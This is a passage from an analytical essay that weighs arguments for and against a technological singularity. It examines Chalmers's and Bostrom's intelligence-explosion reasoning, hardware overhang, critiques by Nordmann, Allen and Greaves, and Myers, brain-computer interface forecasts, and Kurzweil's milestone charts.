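| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. With steady gains, the machines pass it in the 49th generation, so the thesis only has to hold up to that point. With halving gains, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the human level. Every machine in that column still builds a better one, as Good described, but there is no explosion. In the last column, intelligence has no ceiling, but the machines need more than 600 generations to reach double the human level. It is therefore not enough for a proponent to show that intelligence has no nearby limit.

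The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains in his commentary. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the gains cannot shrink towards zero. This keeps the argument valid, but its conclusion then depends on the premise that such generations will exist. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument for this premise. He thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. Thorstad later did, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

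Chalmers's positive evidence is thin. He points out that small differences in ability between people can lead to huge differences in what they design, as with Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person. But Turing built on other people's mathematics, and we can infer little from the comparison about what a machine 10% cleverer than Turing could do. He also finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence. That seems right, but it shows only that greater intelligence is possible, not how hard it is to reach.

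"10% more intelligent" also has no meaning without a scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and he asks only for a scale that fits our ordinary judgements. He also offers a version that does not use the notion of intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programs might write better programs still. Gains in that ability must also bring gains in others, such as the ability to do science, because an explosion in programming skill alone would be of little interest outside the software industry. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations an open question, though he expects enough of them to make an explosion interesting.

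Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers thought the parody might fail because we may not know how to train the first superteacher, and because pupils' brains have limited capacity. A proponent can reply that AI designers can build a new system, whereas teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. That difference is real, but it is a fact about AI that doesn't follow from Good's reasoning alone.

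### What Chalmers allows could stop it

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. **Situational defeaters** are disasters, such as nuclear war, and shortages of resources, such as energy or money. **Motivational defeaters** are disinclination, where people or machines don't want to build anything more intelligent, and active prevention, where someone stops them by law, force or cutting off funds. Machines might decline to build successors because people designed them that way or because they concluded that successors would not be in their interests.

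Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power might then develop the machines first. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) also considers a motivational defeater, disinclination, the most likely, though not very likely.

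The qualifier "absent defeaters" does not make the argument empty, because diminishing returns or a low ceiling on intelligence would make a premise false rather than count as defeaters. Shortages are harder to classify. If a brilliant machine cannot get enough chips to test its designs, we could say either that a defeater stopped it from using its ability or that it never had the ability. Chalmers notes that the line is blurry and says this doesn't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for forecasting, because his conclusion could be true even in a world where such shortages always prevent superintelligence. He also points out that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of resources.

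### Speed, copying and shared learning

The table gives the number of generations, not years. If each generation takes two years, 49 of them take 98 years, which is longer than "within decades" suggests. To get a faster transition, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain. A machine that thought ten times as fast as humans would finish the 49 generations in about ten years, if designing a successor required only thinking.

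If the machines also double their own speed in each generation, all 49 generations fit into just under four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985. Yudkowsky condensed it in 1996, though Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing his estimate. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity. But it relies on an assumption from Kurzweil's side of the debate, that every two years of research will keep doubling the speed of computers, so the end of Moore's law would weaken it more than it would weaken Good's argument.

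A mind can become faster without becoming cleverer. Hutter imagines a society of simulated people in which everything speeds up equally, and asks whether anyone inside would notice an explosion. Perhaps no one would, but people outside would see the results. Chalmers asks us to consider a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a staff of the same size and talent would have to work 158 million times as fast to match it. Such a group's abilities would far exceed ours even if no member were cleverer than J. Robert Oppenheimer.

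AI systems can also be copied. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the next engineer has to start from the beginning. Once a company has one AI system that can do an engineer's job, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Each copy starts with everything the original knew, and developers can add what one copy learns to the others. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of ten advantages that Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, expects digital minds to have. He stresses how much humans have achieved with brains only modestly different from other apes', and expects the much larger changes possible in machines to matter even more.

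If the proportionality thesis is false, proponents can still appeal to speed and copying. Even in the column that levels off at 1.21, a million fast copies of the last machine could do an enormous amount of research. They would be less useful than a million different researchers, though, because they would tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's version, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), concerns the speed of the transition rather than whether it will happen. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he divides the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, which he calls optimisation power, by the system's resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance:

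rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

This formula is true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever makes a given effort produce a smaller gain, but it helps show what each side has to assume. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth, recalcitrance proportional to I gives linear growth, and recalcitrance proportional to 1/I gives hyperbolic growth. Researchers now try to estimate which case applies to AI software using a returns parameter, the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

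Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of raising human intelligence. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns, for instance, and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. He gives several reasons why it could be low for a machine near the human level:

- **Algorithms.** Researchers might have everything in place except one key insight, and then find it.
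- **Content.** A machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the whole internet.
- **Hardware.** Its owners could buy many times more computing power within a short time.

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the system, to rise. Success would attract money and researchers, and eventually the system would contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do, a point he calls the crossover. From then on, each gain would increase the effort behind the next. He concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and a few years, though he does not rule out decades.

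The reading group found serious gaps in this argument. An early commenter asked why a human-level machine would still have the internet left to read, when reading it is such an obvious way to reach human level. Companies have since trained language models on a large part of the internet while those models were still well below human level at most jobs, which supports the commenter's point. Similarly, if more computing power helps, developers will usually have bought a lot of it before a machine reaches human level.

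The crossover may also be further away than it seems. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, which is real but negligible feedback. A system has to do most of the work of improving itself before the feedback becomes significant. More effort also doesn't guarantee faster progress. The summary compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several measures of the technologies' performance, and finds surprisingly little connection.

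### Why a delay could make it more sudden

Many sceptics accept that computers will have enough power for human-level AI but doubt that anyone will soon know how to program it. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what follows if the sceptics are right. Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that the later human-level AI arrives, the more sudden the intelligence explosion is likely to be.

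If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford to run it. They will have no spare computers for extra copies, so progress afterwards can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea. If they find it after twenty years, and AI chips have kept improving at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, the money that would have paid for one system at the start will pay for about 2,900. Sandberg calls the surplus a "hardware overhang" and says it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity.

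Training one of today's AI systems takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained its first human-level system will already own enough hardware to run a great many copies, without waiting years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* goes further and describes an explosion that needs no new hardware, in which AI systems find better algorithms and training methods for existing chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

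Sandberg's reason for expecting slow software progress is in tension with the argument for a late, sharp explosion. He thinks the crucial insights are rare and that extra people don't speed them up much, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten. But if that is true of human researchers, it should also be true of 2,900 copies of an AI researcher, and a late singularity could be smooth. He could reply that the owners would use the spare hardware to run a few copies much faster, since a fast researcher could do ten years of thinking in one. That would speed up the thinking, but it wouldn't shorten a month-long experiment.

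## The objection that the idea is too simple

Both cases for a singularity fit into a sentence or two, and some critics think they are too simple. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the story attracts people because it is simple but goes wrong because of what it leaves out. He wrote the essay for a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

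### One curve for every field

Nordmann doubted that technology was accelerating at all, but his better argument works even if it is. He argued that Moore's law held for so long because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it, so the law helped to bring about the progress it predicted. If that is right, the curve is good evidence about an industry that organised itself around a target, but very weak evidence about fields that have no such target or don't know how to reach the one they have.

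According to Nordmann, believers in the singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely, although chip engineers have never denied that it will meet physical limits. The engineers worry about whether nanotechnology can prolong the law, while the believers assume it can. The believers then apply the same growth curve to nanotechnology itself, biotechnology and the sciences of the mind.

The complaint about limits is unfair to Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to end and relies on a longer trend in the price of computation. The complaint about other fields is much harder to answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also makes it in *The Singularity Is Far*. He shares Kurzweil's ethical outlook but finds that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans.

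One of Nordmann's examples is the "lab on a chip", a small device that makes many measurements on a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform medical diagnosis, and people were already worrying about what doctors should tell patients whose tests revealed an incurable disease years in advance. Nordmann pointed out that someone would first have to work out what the measurements meant, which required advances in pathology, physiology and systems biology. Doctors already had more data than they could use. The trend was real, but it improved only one of the things that diagnosis depends on.

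Nordmann mentions machines that improve themselves only in passing, so his objection is a serious problem for Kurzweil's argument but hardly touches Good's.

### The forecast for brain–computer interfaces

Nordmann's main example is the brain–computer interface, which lets a person send messages to a computer using brain signals. By his account, people could send 2 bits a minute this way in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. He describes an argument, without saying who made it, that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020 if that rate of progress continued. He also quotes a more cautious claim, from a 2002 report by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, that such methods could complement speech and sometimes replace it.

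The table compares the forecast with later results, using Nordmann's 8 bits per letter and assuming six characters per word, including the space.

| Year | Interface or projection | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nordmann's starting figure | 2 |
| 2006 | Nordmann's second figure | 40 |
| 2020 | projection, same number of bits added each year | 173 |
| 2020 | projection, same percentage growth each year | 1.4 million |
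| 2021 | attempted handwriting, 90 characters a minute | 720 |
| 2023 | attempted speech, 62 words a minute | about 3,000 |
| – | ordinary conversation, 150 words a minute | about 7,200 |

The date of 2020 doesn't follow from these figures. Growth from 2 to 40 bits in four years is a doubling about every eleven months, and at that rate the interfaces would have matched the speed of speech around 2013. If they had gained the same number of bits each year instead, they would have reached only about four words a minute by 2020. Matching speech in 2020 would have required a doubling about every 22 months, which is close to Moore's law. This may be a coincidence, but it looks as if someone took the starting point from neuroscience and the growth rate from the chip industry, which is what Nordmann was complaining about.

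The starting point is doubtful too. In a well-known 2002 review, Wolpaw and colleagues put the best interfaces of the time at 10 to 25 bits a minute. A rise from 25 to 40 bits a minute in four years would have been unremarkable.

Nordmann thought the forecast ignored the critical limit, which was how hard a user had to concentrate to send each bit. Sending bits this way was far more tedious than talking. To make it easier, he wrote, researchers would have to know much more about how specific thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain.

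The forecast did fail, but the interfaces then improved a great deal. In 2021 Willett and colleagues reported that a paralysed man could write 90 characters a minute by trying to move his hand as if he held a pen. Two years later they decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, though about one word in four was wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) got 97.5% of words right for a man who conversed at his own pace, roughly 32 words a minute. In 2025 Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, getting at most 74% of the words right. The top speeds were about half the speed of conversation, and only a handful of people, with electrodes implanted in their brains, had reached them.

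These teams made the interfaces less tedious without learning much about thoughts. They recorded from areas of the brain that control movement while the user tried to say or write known sentences, and trained software to match the signals to the words. The user then only had to try to speak. Nordmann was therefore right that something other than the bit rate was holding the technology back, but he overestimated how much science was needed to overcome it. The method also can't produce words faster than the user tries to say them, because it works by decoding those attempts.

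### Why experts might stay silent

Nordmann also asks why a claim he finds so weak meets so little resistance from scientists. A living cell, or a chip with billions of transistors, is too complex for any one discipline, so experts now study such things in mixed teams. Each expert is strict about extraordinary claims in her own subject but has to trust her colleagues' claims about theirs. In an expensive project, they all want to believe that their contributions will combine into something much greater. As Nordmann puts it, "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". In a brain interface project, for example, the engineer might assume that the neuroscientist will explain what the signals mean, while the neuroscientist assumes that better electrodes will make their meaning obvious.

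This is plausible, but Nordmann gives no case in which it happened. It could explain the silence of people inside such projects, but Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did not need a mixed team to reach their conclusions. Experts were not generally silent either, since about ten of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper were sceptical. The same pressures would discourage criticism of a true claim as much as a false one, so the explanation is a reason not to count experts' silence as agreement, but it isn't evidence against the claim itself.

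### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more technical objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which MIT's *Technology Review* published in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) and *Existential risk from AI* reproduce long passages from the article.

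Allen and Greaves mainly argued that better hardware does not automatically bring better software. A faster computer runs today's programs faster, but a singularity needs more intelligent programs, and they thought that nobody could write those without first understanding human cognition scientifically. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument step by step and lists two other routes to the software, duplicating a brain and creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves had to show that none of the three routes would produce it before 2045.

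Allen and Greaves expected understanding to come slowly because scientific discovery is irregular. Long stretches of laboratory work lead to sudden, unpredictable insights, and a new theory can make researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. They also argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the further scientists go in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They thought even a complete map of the brain would not be enough. In an analogy that appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared it to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which doesn't tell you how the bird flies.

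The blog post *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) explains why better tools seem to accelerate progress on some problems but not others. Kurzweil likes to point out that sequencing the human genome started slowly and finished ahead of schedule. But the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, so better tools led directly to faster progress. With other problems, each 1% improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. If the tools double in power every year, each improvement takes about 3.3 years, so exponential progress in the tools produces only steady progress on the problem.

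The post's example of a problem with a brake was speech recognition, where research seemed in 2010 to be giving diminishing returns. Within a few years, neural networks trained on much more data had made it far more accurate. There may still be a brake on understanding the brain, but the example shows how hard it is to tell a permanent brake from a pause that ends when someone finds a better method.

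### Kurzweil's reply

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, because the essay cited only Kurzweil's 2001 article. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied, as he had before, that this is true of each method of computing but not of the overall trend. IEEE Spectrum had already complained that he answered every objection this way, as if Moore's law would overcome any obstacle.

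His new argument was a comparison with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. In the same way, he argued, the overall trend in technology is predictable even though each project is not.

The comparison works only if progress is the sum of many small, independent contributions. Relative to the total, random variation in such a sum shrinks with the square root of the number of contributions. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so the variation is less than one part in a hundred billion. With 10,000 equally important projects it would be about 1%, and with five decisive breakthroughs about 45%. The price of computation may well be close to the case with thousands of projects, but understanding cognition, which Allen and Greaves were writing about, sounds much more like the case with five breakthroughs.

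### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain looks. Allen and Greaves had written that every structure in the brain is unique, which Kurzweil called impossible because such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe. That figure is about right if the design has to list every connection. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so doing this for each of 100 trillion connections takes about 460 trillion bytes.

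But he said the brain's design comes from the genome, which is tiny by comparison. It has about three billion base pairs of four kinds, which makes 800 million bytes by his count. Much of it repeats, so he thought lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must consist mostly of repeated patterns. He counted about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising module in the cortex, and about ten billion of a simpler one in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Learning adds a lot of information later, but AI systems can learn too.

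Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome was 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and 30 to 100 million in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. A writer for Science 2.0 objected that sequences aren't unimportant just because they appear in several places. Lossless compression would not discard them, but the objection has some merit, because the copies differ slightly and those differences take up space. Programs designed to compress human DNA without loss usually save only about a fifth of it, which leaves more than 600 million bytes. Kurzweil could instead get close to 50 million by counting only the small part of the genome that natural selection seems to preserve. The choice of figure matters little, because even 600 million bytes is less than a hundred-thousandth of 460 trillion.

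The developmental biologist P. Z. Myers had attacked the argument itself a year earlier, when Kurzweil used it in a talk. *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) compares the genome to a seed that starts a long process. Many later interactions add information, so the seed's size does not limit the complexity of the result. Myers likened the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and announcing how little information it takes to create Microsoft Word. He wrote that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome does not specify the differences.

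The comparison with Word is weaker than it looks, because programmers add Word to a computer from outside, much as experience adds knowledge to a brain, and Kurzweil had already allowed for learning. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* makes the point better. Kurzweil says that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment", but no such brain exists, because experience helps to build the brain as well as filling it with memories. The visual cortex needs signals from the eyes to organise itself, and the areas for movement need the body to work against gravity.

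On one reading, Kurzweil is still right. Mathematicians measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and by this measure a few lines of code contain as much information as the billion digits of π they print. But the program needs a computer to run it. The genome's equivalent is a living cell in a womb, followed by a childhood, and Kurzweil's 50 million bytes include none of that. He can answer that ordinary childhoods differ enormously and nearly all of them produce a working brain, so the environment can't be supplying trillions of bytes of precise instructions. Even identical twins have different wiring, and both can think. The differences between neurons that Myers stressed would matter a great deal for copying a particular person's mind, but much less for building a mind of some kind.

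That helps Kurzweil answer anyone who says an artificial brain would need trillions of lines of code. But it doesn't show when one could be built, because a short design can be very hard to find. A 16-byte encryption key, for example, can be too hard for all the computers on Earth to find. Both men also agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design by reading the genome.

Myers had a better objection to the timetable, which was that Kurzweil had not measured how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning it. His exponential curve therefore had no starting point and no rate. Myers remarked that a penny in the bank would not make him a millionaire in twenty years. It would if the money doubled every nine months, so without a measured rate we can't tell whether neuroscience is advancing fast enough to meet Kurzweil's timetable.

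### Training instead of understanding

Both sides mostly argued about how soon scientists would understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scientists might not have to understand it, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. One participant in a forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, thought Allen was too concerned with replicating human intelligence.

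The forum participant was closer to what happened, since developers made their largest advances without scanning brains. They built large neural networks, loosely inspired by biology, and trained them on huge amounts of text and other data. Nobody programmed in the rules of grammar or common sense that the networks now follow, and researchers still have trouble explaining how they work inside. In 2010, Kurzweil's critics often complained that nobody could predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Ten years later AlphaFold, also a trained neural network, did so for many proteins about as accurately as experiments could.

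This greatly weakens Allen and Greaves's claim that developers need a deep understanding of cognition before they can build better software. They gave inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance as an example of something AI could not do. The same forum participant suspected that once an AI could do that, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have been able to make such inferences for years, so either he was right or the example was a poor test of intelligence. The gap between hardware and software has also narrowed, because developers can often make a trained system more capable by using more computing power.

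Kurzweil's side of the exchange looks only partly better. He said in 2011 that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". But he was defending brain research as a way to speed AI up, and if AI didn't need the brain's design, it hardly matters how many bytes that design takes. Trained networks do illustrate his general idea that a short design plus a lot of learning can achieve a lot. A programmer can define a language model in a few hundred lines of code, while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion learned numbers. They also illustrate Myers's point, since the code can't produce such a model without a data centre and a large part of the internet to train on.

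Training only partly answers the complexity brake argument. Allen and Greaves could say that the abilities AI still lacks will require real understanding, or that the brake applies to AI research itself, where each improvement may take more work than the last. But either would be a new claim about machine learning, and evidence that the brain is hard to study would not support it.

### How far a simple trend can be trusted

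A simple forecast can still be right. Someone who uses a very simple rule to predict that computers will be cheaper in ten years will probably do better than someone with a detailed theory of the chip market.

Nagy and colleagues tested rules of this kind in 2013 on 62 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals. For various past dates, they fitted each rule to the costs known by then and compared its forecasts with later costs. The best of the six rules was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two give similar forecasts because production also tends to grow exponentially.

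This is good evidence against a sceptic who dismisses all extrapolation as naive. But the test covered only the costs of products that companies were already making and selling. We cannot use it to predict when a product that nobody knows how to make will arrive, or what people will be able to do with a cheaper one. The errors also grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. If Wright's law is the true cause, prices fall because people keep producing and investing more, which fits Nordmann's view that the chip industry had to work to keep Moore's law going.

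*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses Kurzweil of picking the trends that suit him, and a commenter there offers transport as a counterexample. A forecaster in 1970 could have drawn a steep curve of travel speed from the stagecoach through the railway and the jet to the Moon rocket. The curve fit the past well, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970, because going faster got expensive and few passengers would pay for it.

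Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the main debates about AI's future are subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, and that the technologies themselves matter less. That fits the disagreement over whether AI is more like computer prices or more like air travel, since we can't settle by measurement which comparison to use. But it doesn't fit the whole dispute, because the speed of brain–computer interfaces was a material question that engineers answered.

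### The comparison with religious prophecy

Critics often explain the idea's appeal by comparing it to religion. In his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum report, Glenn Zorpette repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks", which refers to some Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to a prominent geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead.

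The resemblance is real in Kurzweil's case. His forecast includes a date, a transformation of humanity, an end to death and the return of the dead. His father died at 57, and *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that loss and is certain that his father will be back soon. The comparison fits Good much less well, since eternal life is not part of his argument.

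The standard reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A man who takes up medicine because his father died of heart disease may still be right about hearts. Beliefs can also have several origins. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil says in his talks that he began to study rates of change because technology companies so often fail because of bad timing. People also don't always believe what they want to be true. *The Consciousness Conundrum*, in IEEE Spectrum, was written by a 54-year-old who was feeling his age and said he would love to believe in the singularity, but it argues that the brain is too complex for anyone to replicate soon.

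A person's motives do matter when we have to rely on his judgement. They are irrelevant to Moravec's equations, which anyone can check, but relevant to Kurzweil's choice of milestones or his grading of his own predictions. The comparison can also become an argument about probability. People have announced many times that the world was about to be transformed, and their record is terrible, so a new announcement should start with a low probability. A proponent can answer that the earlier prophets had no mechanism or measurements to offer, which is a fair reason to raise the probability but not to ignore the record.

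Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found no tendency for forecasters to expect it just before their own deaths, as they might if they hoped it would save them. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, which is soon enough to be exciting but leaves time for most people to forget the prediction.

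## Whether the historical record shows acceleration

Kurzweil (2005) drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* to show that acceleration is much older than computers. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with the age of each milestone on the horizontal axis and the time until the next one on the vertical axis. By his dates, two billion years passed between the first life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten, and the points fall close to a straight line.

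### Why the milestones form a line

A list of events can produce this line whether or not events became more frequent. A historian would get it, for example, by picking two events from each tenfold range of age, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Age of event (years) | Years until the next event | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,840 | 68% |
| 3,160 | 2,160 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 684 | 68% |
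| 316 | 216 | 68% |
| 100 | 68 | 68% |

If the ratio of the gap between events to their age is constant, plotting gap against age on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the algebra for any such even spacing and a reason people would space events this way. A writer who wants to cover a very long period and end with events readers remember needs a scale that becomes finer towards the present.

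The line also puts the singularity near the present whenever someone draws it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone like Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen. Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before his book came out. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to 2005, it implied a major invention about once a week.

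Kurzweil answered that extending the line is "utterly invalid", because an axis that counts years before the present cannot run into the future. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. This answers Drum's joke, but it also means the chart supports no date for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the 2045 forecast mainly to computing hardware instead. Kurzweil's answer also gives no way to tell a real acceleration from the historian's habit in the table.

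Some acceleration is beyond doubt. Stone Age people made very similar hand axes for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody thinks an average two centuries of that period brought as much change as the years from 1800 to 2000. The chart also shows a smooth and regular rate, but a list maker's habits could explain that regularity.

### Fifteen lists

Critics also accused Kurzweil of choosing events that suited him. *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) criticizes the chart for including personal computers but leaving out spaceflight. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, his published list of sources, cites research papers on early fossils, but those papers support the dates of the events, not his choice of events.

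*Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) reproduces a better objection from Myers. Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as milestones. Myers pointed out that a biologist could find similar divisions in the ancestry of cows, and asked whether cows were heading for a singularity too. Any living species belongs to a small, recent group within a larger, older one, so tracing its ancestry tends to produce milestones that get closer together towards the present. Kurzweil could correctly reply that cows never developed technology, but then the billions of years before technology would add very little to his case.

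Kurzweil's main reply to the charge that he had picked events to fit the trend was to combine fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points were more scattered but followed the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled two of the lists, grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones", which also gave a similar line.

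This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Kurzweil invented the pattern by picking odd events, but it doesn't help if all the list makers share a bias. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes this point against himself as well as Kurzweil. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) presents his own list, in which the great events of the past 40,000 years arrive at intervals that keep halving and converge on about 2040. He warned readers that he might be biased, because he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the convergence happen.

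Schmidhuber also noticed that the historians Kurzweil used all lived at about the same time. A historian in 1525 might have picked Western printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much as the period from four to eight. Schmidhuber (2012) raised the same doubt in an update of the paper.

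Kurzweil's fifteen modern lists don't meet this objection. He would need lists made by people who lived long ago, or a way to count events that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of importance.

### An exponential or a hyperbola?

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in his milestones exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a hyperbola fits them much better. Using Modis's dates, he fitted the formula

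milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

and got an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.999). This curve reaches infinity in 2029, the year in which Kurzweil expects human-level AI. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had not noticed, since the book shows a hyperbola of the same type a few pages later.

The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, argues that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd, because it fits twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000 into fourteen years, the next twenty into seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, an infinite amount of progress would fit into 28 years. But if the rate of progress simply doubles every decade, which is Kurzweil's usual claim, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and total progress never becomes infinite in finite time. Bess's objection therefore applies to the hyperbola in the milestone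 data but not to the exponential that Kurzweil says he believes in.

Korotayev takes the close fit as a sign of a real regularity, and he points out that Alexander Panov, in Moscow, compiled a similar list without knowing of Modis's. But a constant of about 2 means that each milestone arrives when roughly half the time between the previous milestone and 2029 has passed, and a list maker who spaces events evenly on a logarithmic scale can produce the same pattern. We should expect a near-perfect fit on either explanation, so the fit can't help us choose between them.

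### S-curves and the missing "knee"

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially turns out to follow an S-curve. The two curves look alike at first, but the table shows how quickly they can separate. Both start at 1 and grow at a continuous rate of 35% a year, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

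| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 33 | 32 | 3% |
| 15 | 191 | 160 | 16% |
| 20 | 1,097 | 523 | 52% |
| 30 | 36,316 | 973 | 97% |

An exponential forecast that is only 3% too high at year 10 is about twice the true figure ten years later.

Modis applied this to Kurzweil's idea that progress has reached the "knee" of its curve, where it turns sharply upwards. He and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential has no knee. If something doubles every decade, about half of the rise on a graph of any hundred years falls in the last ten, so the curve always seems to turn upwards near the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. Kelly reproduces drawings by Philip Winston in which adding ten more years to the graph makes the part that looked vertical almost flat.

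Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that its effects change as it grows. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas the same eightfold growth from 10 million changed the world. This reply is sensible, but it replaces the knee with a threshold, and we can't locate that threshold from the shape of the curve.

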